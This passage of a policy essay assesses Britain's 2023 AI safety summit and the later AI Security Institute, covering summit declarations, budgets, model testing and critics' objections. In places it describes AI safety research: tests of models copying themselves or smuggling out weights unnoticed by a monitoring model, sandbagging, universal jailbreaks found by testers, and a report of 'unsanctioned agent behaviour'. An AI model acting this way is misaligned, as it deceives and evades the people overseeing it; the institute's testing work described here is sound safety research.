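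Several of the twelve companies would probably have published frameworks without the Seoul summit, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such documents to September 2023, eight months earlier. The deadline is a more plausible cause for companies such as Naver in South Korea or G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which had less contact with the people who invented the idea. METR's comparison also refers to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and to California's Senate Bill 53, so legislators have since taken up some of the same subjects. A company that publishes a framework may not follow it.

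The ministers did worse, since the Paris statement includes no thresholds and does not mention the plan to produce them. Speaking on the podcast Tools and Weapons in May 2026 about the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model, Sunak was still calling for a threshold to determine which developers must submit their models for testing. He said that nobody had yet specified "what threshold needs to be met" or who would decide.

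### What France wanted from Paris

The French government wanted the third summit to cover more than AI's dangers. The organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI sector and to present the region as a credible competitor to America and China, according to AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Macron promoted French nuclear power as a way to run data centres. His main themes were innovation, investment, the environment and wider access to AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, co-hosted the summit.

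The Paris statement set six priorities, including access for poorer countries, the future of work, and AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet". Nine countries launched a platform for public-interest AI, and governments agreed to track AI's effects on energy use and jobs.

On safety, however, the signatories commended the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there", in the version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website. The only risk they promised to keep addressing in that passage was the risk to "information integrity". They did not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of human control.

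A note in the copy published as Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses of AI. This cannot explain the omission, because the earlier summits had the same limit, according to the note, and governments still wrote about loss of control at both and about biological weapons at Seoul.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

JD Vance, the American vice-president, opened his speech in Paris by saying he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He told the other leaders that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (the Spectator published the speech as *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Macron gave his closing address after Vance had left, DW reported. In it he replied that he also wanted to cut red tape, but that people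 would not trust AI without some regulation.

The American government did not publicly explain why it refused to sign the statement. According to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, American officials had reportedly objected to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". That objection fits Vance's speech, but the statement was mostly about access, growth and jobs and contained little of the safety language he attacked.

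Britain gave almost the opposite reason. Its spokesman told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided "harder questions around national security" (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a spokesman as saying that the text did not reflect British policy on opportunity or security. The Law Gazette concluded that Britain found the statement too vague, while America disliked regulation. Downing Street insisted that its decision was not about the United States.

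If this was the real reason, Britain refused to sign partly because the statement did too little about the dangers emphasised at the Bletchley summit, and the refusal would show that Britain still cared about them. Five months later, in a written answer to a peer, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the explanation in nearly the same words. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability.

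But some outsiders doubted the explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

Britain's later conduct also counts against the official account. In 2026, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has one vague sentence on the importance of security and less on global governance than the Paris statement. By the standards British ministers applied in Paris, they should have refused again. This time the United States signed too, and the text did not contain the words "inclusive" or "sustainable". Two summits are too few to prove that Britain was following Washington, and ministers may simply have decided that another refusal was not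 worth the trouble. Still, Britain's decisions at the two summits fit America's decisions better than they fit the reasons ministers gave.

### New Delhi, and the plans for Geneva

India, which hosted the first summit of the series in the global South, wanted AI to reach more of the world. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, begins with the principle of "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" and sets out seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and cheaper access to computing. In it, governments take note of a charter for spreading AI, a collection of successful uses, and a "Trusted AI Commons" of technical tools and benchmarks, all of them voluntary. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

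The India summit did better at attracting money and signatures. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost from it. The signatories included the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, despite their disagreements on other issues. China endorsed the declaration but was "all but absent" from the summit. According to TIME, the event was, like the Paris summit, as much a trade fair and an advertisement for its host as a diplomatic meeting.

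Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". In February 2026, the Swiss president said it would focus on international law and urged smaller nations to organise so that a few powers would not govern AI alone (BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). The government's later plans are broader. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists two priorities, which are to spread prosperity through AI and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

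In August, the government put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its objectives for the summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The official description of the summit mentions safety again, but not frontier risk, even though the government settled this direction months after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos.

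### What continued under the new titles

Work on severe risk continued after governments dropped the subject from their main declarations. The best example is the international scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio's panel published the interim version before Seoul, the first full edition in January 2025, before Paris, and a second edition in February 2026, before New Delhi. The summits still give it a deadline and an audience. At Seoul, governments welcomed the report and said they would use it to guide their policies, but they did not mention it in the Paris and New Delhi texts. In Paris they instead supported a separate scientific panel at the United Nations.

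The company frameworks also survived, as did the network of safety institutes, despite America's partial withdrawal from it. Sunak had hoped the network would go further and let other countries rely on the British institute's finding that a model was acceptable, and on American test results too. Brad Smith compared this to aviation, where countries recognise each other's safety certificates for new aircraft. But by May 2026 Sunak could say only that he hoped governments were discussing the idea.

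Contact with China is harder to judge. China signed at Bletchley, attended in Seoul without signing the ministers' statement, and signed in Paris and New Delhi, though it sent almost nobody to New Delhi. This record shows that China will endorse broad language about AI, but it gives little evidence of whether Chinese officials still discuss dangerous models with anyone through the summits.

Sunak says it is good that the summits have continued and fine that each has had a different theme, and he praised New Delhi for its attention to health, education and farming in poorer countries. But he thinks Paris moved away from the agenda set at Bletchley. He blames an American administration that saw any concern with safety as an obstacle to growth, and people elsewhere who had added social questions to the safety agenda. He argues that national security can keep the support of all parties, while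 social questions divide them.

The reported American objection to "inclusive" AI supports Smith on this, but Vance attacked safety by name, so a narrower agenda might not have satisfied him. Smith also argues that adding topics makes a group of countries harder to hold together, yet the broadest declarations attracted the most countries. The declarations did lose content as topics were added, because a text acceptable to nearly ninety governments cannot commit any of them to much.

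### Why the subject changed

American politics is the most popular explanation for the change. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, claimed that Vance's speech had "reset the global dialogue" on AI policy. NPR presenter Leila Fadel said the summits were "becoming less and less about safety" when she introduced a report by Shivaram (2025), *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*.

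Much of the change came before Donald Trump returned to office. In the Seoul Declaration, six months before the American election, leaders were already calling the third meeting the "AI Action Summit" and putting innovation and inclusivity on the same level as safety. President Biden's government was among the signatories. The Paris statement is a poor guide to what Washington wanted, because the United States rejected it.

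American politics helps to explain why the threshold plan had little chance of recovering after Paris. As Sunak observed, nearly all the frontier models come from the United States, so thresholds that Washington rejected would have meant little. The Trump administration did return to the problem of severe risk when a particular model made it urgent, but without an international agreement. According to Smith, persuasion from the White House was one of the main reasons Anthropic held back Mythos in 2026.

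If American politics was decisive, the later texts are not evidence that the Bletchley summit was badly designed or that only a few enthusiasts cared about it. The summit's timing would also have been more valuable, because the fifteen months between Bletchley and Paris would have been a rare period when the US government was willing to sign detailed language about severe risk. A first summit held in 2025 would have missed it. Whatever the safety community did to bring the summit forward would therefore count for more than the later declarations suggest.

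A second explanation is that any series of summits broadens as the host changes. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* takes this view, and the later hosts' priorities support it. South Korea's technology minister used the Seoul summit to promote low-power chips, Macron promoted nuclear electricity, and Modi's government promoted cheap access to AI for developing countries. Sunak had also chosen a subject that suited Britain.

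This explains why governments added new topics, but it doesn't explain as well why they dropped the old one. The French could have discussed jobs and energy and still published the thresholds that were already being developed, just as the Seoul ministers had discussed both weapons risks and green computing.

But if the summits moved away from frontier risk mainly because the hosts changed, that move is little evidence of who was responsible for Bletchley. Bletchley's lasting value would then be mostly the habit of meeting, and a future host could put severe risk back on the agenda, though Switzerland has not chosen to so far.

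The explanation least flattering to Britain is that the early focus on severe risk depended on a few people in London. If so, severe risk would stay on the agenda while they helped run the summits and disappear afterwards, which is what happened. Sunak's government co-chaired the Seoul summit, which produced the most detailed text on severe risk of the series. Britain was only a guest in Paris and New Delhi. Sunak says Labour kept some members of his summit team, so some of the expertise remained, but they no longer controlled the agenda.

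France and India had both signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which accepted that a model might deceive people or copy itself and promised work on thresholds. When they later hosted summits, neither included these points in its main declaration. They were evidently willing to agree when British officials drafted the text and asked for their signatures, but did not care enough to continue without that pressure. America's change of government cannot fully account for this, since many other signatories of the Seoul statement also signed in Paris and could have asked for a sentence about thresholds.

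This makes the London explanation the strongest of the three for why the summits moved away from severe risk, while the hosts' interests explain what replaced it. If few other governments would have chosen frontier risk in 2023, the people who put it on the British agenda made a larger difference to the Bletchley Declaration than they could have if many governments had shared that priority. But the lack of support elsewhere also made the declaration's subject unlikely to outlast British control of the summits. The things that lasted mostly had their own staff or published promises, such as Bengio's panel, the institutes and the company frameworks.

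## What became of the institute after 2023

AISI has operated under three prime ministers and in two departments. Sunak lost power eight months after he launched it, Keir Starmer's Labour government kept but renamed it, and Andy Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office when he dissolved DSIT. A public body can survive such changes and still lose its original purpose, so AISI's remit and research matter more here than its survival.

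### What the budget figures cover

Ministers, journalists and AISI itself have published very different figures for its funding, mostly because the figures cover different periods.

| Figure | Who gave it, and when | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Sunak's government, April 2023 | Initial funding for the Taskforce, with no end date |
| £240 million | Labour's Spending Review, June 2025 | Four financial years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
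| £360 million | The New York Times, May 2026 | Not stated |
| £66 million | AISI, late 2026 | Each financial year |
| £120 million | The Treasury, October 2026 | Not stated, but additional to earlier funding |

The AI Security Institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers four years, so the institute's share averages £60 million a year. That is close to the £66 million a year the institute reports as its funding.

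The £360 million is more than five times the annual budget, so it must be a total over several years. It may combine the original £100 million, the £240 million and some funding for the years between, but it cannot include the £120 million, which came five months later.

The New York Times article, as it appeared in The Star, compared this £360 million with the $10 million that the American institute was due to receive in 2026 alone. AISI's yearly budget of £66 million is about $88 million at the article's exchange rate, or about nine times the American budget, rather than the 48 times implied by the article's figures.

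Ministers announced the extra £120 million four days before the October 2026 Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If they spread it over the last three years of the existing settlement, it would add £40 million a year to the £60 million average, an increase of two-thirds. Sunak's ministers had promised to fund AISI to the end of the decade if it still needed the money, and Labour has so far kept that promise.

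### The same people, and no statute

A Labour prime minister now relies on AISI, which is run largely by people who helped to create it under a Conservative one. Henry de Zoete, its director since August 2026, set it up while advising Sunak. According to his government biography, he also helped to lead Britain's negotiations for the Seoul summit and returned to government in March 2026 as an adviser in DSIT. Ian Hogarth is still the chair. Jade Leung became vice-chair in September (the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)), and Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, has been there from the beginning.

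AISI's legal position has not changed either. It is still part of a government department and has no law of its own, so ministers can merge or close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, which they called "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. Antony Declercq, an AISI official, led the government's work on designing institutions to regulate AI security (RAND's *Antony Declercq*), but he has since left for a think tank and the legislation has not appeared. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a supporter of the bill blamed "competing priorities" for the delay and suggested AISI as the regulator.

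### What the renaming dropped

When the UK government launched AISI in November 2023, it said the institute would explore all the risks of frontier AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, his department, DSIT, said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on serious risks to security, and a new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. Kyle nevertheless said in DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that AISI's work "won't change".

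The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, mostly supports Kyle. Three of its six areas, cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science and criminal misuse, would suit any security agency. But another, autonomous systems, is the loss-of-control work of 2023 under a different heading, and covers models that might "autonomously cause catastrophic harms".

According to the agenda, researchers had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. The researchers also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability from its testers. For example, a model might behave well until it sees evidence that the date of the tests has passed. This work suggests that the institute's interests went beyond hackers and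 terrorists.

AISI also kept some of its work on social harms. The remaining two areas are manipulation by AI, including one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and society's resilience, a new subject for 2025 that covers problems such as overreliance on AI and changes in the labour market. The main topics AISI dropped, at least from its published agenda, were therefore bias and free speech. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its research, and the agenda does not break down the budget by topic, so managers could have moved many researchers from autonomy to crime without outsiders noticing.

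More recent evidence suggests that they did not abandon the subject. AISI still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, and on 30 November 2026 it published a warning from its two most senior managers. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that AI which improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes both passages.

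Burnham read out to a committee of MPs their conclusion that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the two men called themselves highly uncertain. By then the institute, which had "Security" in its name, was giving a prime minister a blunter warning about loss of control than anything in its founding paper.

### How AISI got to test the models

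The early access that Sunak announced in June 2023 led to an argument about what access meant. British negotiators asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. According to TIME, officials soon realised that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and admitted privately that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

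AISI's testers then had to stop the companies from watching the tests, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and in return the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. They use harmless substitutes instead. For example, a tester might ask for help with experiments on a safe virus, assuming that a model that can help with those could also help with experiments on a dangerous one.

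By November 2024 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME's sources said the Gemini test found no significant new dangers.

### What the tests found

After two years of testing, AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50%, and one model had completed a task that could require ten years' experience. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models were also helping people without scientific training succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

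AISI's best-known work came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and restricted its release. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. By May it had also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a test corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need about 20 hours. The test network lacked the defenders a real company would have, but the result gave governments more definite evidence than a developer's description of its own product.

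AISI also measures how quickly dangerous abilities spread to models that anyone can download. In 2026 it found that two leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare once a company announces a worrying new ability.

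### Did companies repair what AISI found?

AISI's staff have found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. In the spring of 2026 they took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips, and they got a chatbot that the New York Times agreed not to name to give instructions for making anthrax. Xander Davies, who leads this work, said the companies try to fix the problems and report back. AISI also tested early versions of the filters Anthropic was developing to block dangerous requests.

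The best numerical evidence of improvement is the time AISI's team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safety rules for almost any request. This rose from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models, which DSIT called a roughly 40-fold improvement.

AISI probably contributed to this, but nobody can say how much. The companies also have their own testers and commercial reasons to strengthen their safeguards, and AISI seldom publishes what it told a company or what the company did about it. In January 2025 TIME concluded that AISI had not yet shown that its tests made models safer. Davies's account is more encouraging, but he was describing his own team's work.

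Outsiders can confirm some of AISI's achievements better than others.

| Achievement | Confirmation from outside AISI |
|---|---|
| Tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch | OpenAI and Anthropic reported them in their launch documents |
| Test of Gemini Ultra before launch | Three unnamed people told TIME |
| Large study of how chatbots persuade people | The journal Science published it |
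| AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents obey harmful requests | A leading machine-learning conference accepted it, and OpenAI and Anthropic cite it, according to AISI |
| Inspect, free software for testing models | TIME reported that businesses and other governments use it |
| Rising cyber scores, the 32-step attack and the 40-fold improvement | AISI's own measurements |

The last row contains the results that ministers quote most, which others would find hard to repeat without the same access to the models. Inspect is easier to check because anyone can download it, and AISI has released dozens of its own tests alongside it.

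AISI also funds outside research. It puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, including a £5 million fund that gives each project up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That fund is enough for at least 25 projects.

### A company can still refuse

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first letting AISI test it, although it had given similar American organisations access. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, and it did not explain why. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relied on the Financial Times, reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. In June the US government had imposed temporary export restrictions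 that kept foreign users from two of Anthropic's models.

AISI could do nothing about the refusal because it has no power to demand access or stop a release. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before. By 25 September, however, there were reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI either (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

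AISI's access to models before release is also limited. The companies do not tell its researchers how they train and build their leading models. The researchers also cannot certify that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving told TIME in 2025 that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks", and that only the companies could run some of the necessary experiments.

Pay is another weakness. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, while some have turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies. The institute therefore depends on people who will accept much less money to spend a few years in public service. Many have done so, but the government cannot be sure that enough people will continue to.

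### Why an institution may outlast a declaration

AISI would be harder to close than a declaration is to drop. A government can drop something it said in one declaration by leaving it out of the next, and the officials who wrote it have often moved on by then. To close AISI, the government would have to dismiss more than 100 specialists who would be hard to replace, abandon the tests they have built and find another use for a budget that the Treasury has already approved to 2030. Ministers who are merely indifferent to AI risk would probably leave the institute alone.

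AISI also has users who would complain. The security agencies work with it, and Australia signed an agreement with it in May 2026 that includes staff exchanges (ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*). The trade body techUK asked for more money for AISI before the October Budget and called it a "welcome win" when ministers agreed (techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026)). After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the matter at Prime Minister's Questions (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). Nobody seems to have complained in a similar way when the Paris summit did not set the risk thresholds it had promised.

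However, DSIT lasted less than four years, even though it had many times AISI's staff and money. The American institute survives, but under another name and with a smaller international role. An institution can also survive by changing its purpose, as the Taskforce did in 2023.

AISI could have gone the same way in 2025. It may have kept its work on loss of control partly because it had already hired specialists in the subject, and managers tend to find work for the experts they have. Another possible reason is that AI systems began to do things that made the research look less speculative. In 2026 AISI reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

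### How much still goes back to 2023?

Most of AISI's funding has come from later governments. Ministers have publicly announced three sums for AISI and the Taskforce: £100 million in 2023, £240 million in 2025 and £120 million in 2026. Labour committed the last two, which make up 78% of the total. These figures leave out annual funding that ministers did not announce in this way, but Labour had a good opportunity to cut AISI in 2025 if its chancellor had thought it a Conservative indulgence.

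AI progress also created new demand for an institute after 2023. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A month later, an attack that Burnham thought AI had assisted disrupted Britain's work and pensions department. If Britain had not already had an institute, ministers would almost certainly have been founding one by then.

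AISI and its predecessor took 11 months to grow from one AI researcher in DSIT to a team of more than 30. A government that began only after the announcement of Mythos in April 2026 and recruited at the same speed would have reached that size in March 2027. It would have faced the autumn's crises with a half-built team, and could not have published findings on Mythos within six days. By this measure, the choices of 2023 mattered in 2026 mainly because they gave Britain a head start.

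The October Budget also suggests what ministers build when security is their main concern. AISI received 29% of the £415 million for AI security. The rest went to biosecurity (including a new laboratory), a centre for finding weaknesses in software and a national cyber defence programme. None of these has a stated role in studying loss of control. Ministers may have seen no need for another body to do it, because AISI already did. But the other programmes resemble the security-minded alternative of 2023, with plenty of work on weapons and hacking and none on loss of control.

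The safety community's remaining influence on AISI is therefore probably greatest in the institute's research on autonomy, alignment and control, and in the people who lead and do that research. A new institute founded in late 2026 would probably have included some of this work, since Burnham now talks about self-improving AI. But it would not have had three years of results, or staff who had worked on the problem when other governments were spending little on it.

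The head start in access to models may not last. It rested on promises that Sunak got from three company heads in 2023, when Washington had no objection. Sunak chose to rely on goodwill, and Labour did not pass the law it promised, so both share responsibility for AISI's weakness now that some companies are less willing to give access. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street said that Burnham had asked the companies to be transparent and was "offering the expertise" of AISI to test their models.

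## Whether the early focus on frontier risk backfired

Critics say Britain's turn to frontier risk drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, let ministers put off legislation, provoked a political reaction against safety work, and gave the leading companies publicity and influence. Judging these charges, like judging the benefits, requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which critics have seldom supplied.

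### Did it draw attention from present harms?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, campaigners and academics called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and the campaign Connected by Data coordinated the letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories.

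They objected that the event was closed and focused on remote risks from systems whose makers also wanted to shape the rules. They cited people who lose a job because of an algorithm or a loan because of their postcode, and people subject to biometric surveillance or discredited predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

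The complaint also came from outside the left. In *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, written for a Conservative readership, Kuszynski (2023) called the summit's focus on existential risk "a waste of time". Computer Weekly reported similar criticism from a panel at a Royal Society event a week before the summit. The panel included an executive of Stability AI.

The usual explanation is that governments can attend to only so many problems at once. Mhairi Aitken, who studies AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in June 2023 that claims about extinction were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations" about AI. The AI Now Institute makes the same complaint and adds that such claims often drew policymakers away from enforcing existing laws. A writer at the Edinburgh Futures Institute was more concerned about expertise, and warned that no field had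 ever made a technology safer by listening to a narrower range of experts.

One part of the charge, that warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms, is easy to test. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

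The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent.

| Study | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | AI's capability to cause them: up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
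| May 2024 | 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans | Impact: down 0.42 on a 10-point scale. Likelihood: up 0.36. Neither significant after correction |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | No significant change in capability, likelihood or impact after correction |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few effects would probably have looked real by chance. The fall of 0.42 only just missed the usual threshold. It is the only result that supports the critics, and it comes from the only study with British participants, but the larger American study a month later did not reproduce it. Participants also consistently thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

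*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing people's alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified, because surveys of public opinion don't measure how ministers spend their time. A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm 8 out of 10, but a prime minister who spends an afternoon discussing dangerous models with chief executives can't spend it discussing dismissal by algorithm with trade unions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves open how governments set their agendas and allocate money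 and expertise.

The evidence on governments is thinner and mixed. At Bletchley, only one of the four roundtables on risk covered democracy, rights and fairness. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. So at least some British politicians noticed the danger of distraction and resisted it.

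The summit also gave its critics an occasion to organise. City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* describes "fringe" events on AI at work being held around the country in response. Funding for the critics' causes also continued, at least in America. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant to the group. Such grants take months to arrange, though, so one made in August would not yet reflect a change of mood that began in May.

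A larger gap in the critics' case is that it doesn't establish what ministers would have done with the time instead. Marsh gives the best answer in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch just after the summit. He thought Britain could have told its new institute to find ways of bringing citizens' assemblies into AI development, and to examine working conditions and environmental costs as well as dangerous capabilities. This would have been feasible, but in April 2023, before the turn to frontier risk, the same ministers were planning to spend the Taskforce's money on British capability and adoption, and had left bias and privacy to existing regulators with no new funding. Without the turn, they would more probably have focused on promoting the industry than on protecting people from it.

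To settle this, someone would need to compare ministers' diaries, DSIT's staffing and the regulators' budgets before and after June 2023. The critics would have a strong case if work on discrimination or surveillance shrank as work on frontier risk grew, but their case would mostly fail if both grew or if the new staff came from industrial policy.

### Did a summit take the place of law?

Before the summit, Amnesty International's *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) called for the event's commitments to "move us closer towards regulation" and away from "alarmist narratives". The AI Now Institute argues more directly that safety efforts have taken the place of regulation. It complains that the vast majority have been voluntary and led by industry, and that they strengthened governments' relationships with the companies. On this view, ministers under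 pressure to act could announce a summit and a testing body, then point to both when asked to legislate.

Sunak's account gives this some support. He told Tools and Weapons that he had been careful to say AISI was "not a regulator". He thought this was essential to winning the companies' trust, because they knew the testers would not use the results as "a stick to beat them". If companies cooperate only because the testers have no power, ministers have a reason to keep it that way, and every successful test makes the voluntary system look sufficient.

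However, ministers if anything came closer to legislating on AI after the 2023 turn to frontier risk than they had been before it. Before the turn, they relied on existing regulators to address risks within their remits, as the journal article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* describes. From the summit onwards, they expected to need binding rules eventually, and Labour then promised them. There is still no bill, but there was none before the summit for the focus on frontier risk to displace.

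Experience elsewhere counts against a more plausible version of the charge, that ChatGPT's release created a brief opportunity for legislation and the summit used it up. Politicians in Brussels and California took up the same concerns about severe risk and wrote them into legislation. So worry about frontier risk doesn't generally make politicians less willing to pass laws, and Britain's reluctance is easier to explain by its governments' wish for investment.

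The focus on extinction may still have weakened public demand for a law. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the advocates chose an argument that could persuade a prime minister but gave later ministers little reason to fear that voters would punish them for not introducing the promised bill.

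The cabinet papers on the King's Speech of November 2023 would be the best evidence. They might show that nobody proposed an AI bill, or that a department proposed one and Downing Street replied that the summit made it unnecessary.

### Did it provoke a reaction against "safety"?

Some American opponents of AI safety say their hostility is a response to what the safety community did. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires from the effective altruism movement. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a few donors.

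On this account, the community's success drew attention to it. Investors who disliked the rules could blame the community because its donors had funded government advisers and its ideas had appeared in the rules. The reaction had practical effects. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on his first day in office, and Vance attacked the safety agenda in Paris three weeks later. According to the AI Now Institute, Republicans have also targeted groups that lobbied for new safety laws.

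Sacks's evidence is poor. He pointed out that 83% of people in a Chinese poll thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in America, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But China and America differ in many other ways, including their media and their experience of economic growth. If he were right, Americans would also worry most about the risks that concern the donors, but Hoes and Gilardi found that their participants were more concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about those risks.

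Britain probably did little to cause the reaction. Sacks attacked American donors, and Trump revoked an American order. Some investors were also hostile before the summit. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that treated fear of AI as another moral panic about a new technology, according to the newsletter piece *Existential Risk?*. He and Sacks would probably have held the same views if Sunak had hosted a conference on AI ethics instead.

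Sunak tentatively blamed the reaction partly on people who used the safety agenda to pursue "slightly more social or socioeconomic issues", which he said gave opponents a reason to reject all of it. He added that he was watching American politics from outside. He gave the EU's AI Act as an example of legislation that could turn reasonable people against the whole agenda.

Landau-Taylor unintentionally offers Sunak some support. He scorns people who worry about superintelligence but credits them with sophisticated arguments. He is harsher about campaigners against misinformation and algorithmic bias, who he thinks want to censor chatbots and have borrowed the name "AI safety" to do it. A Republican who shared that opinion might well have come to distrust the name.

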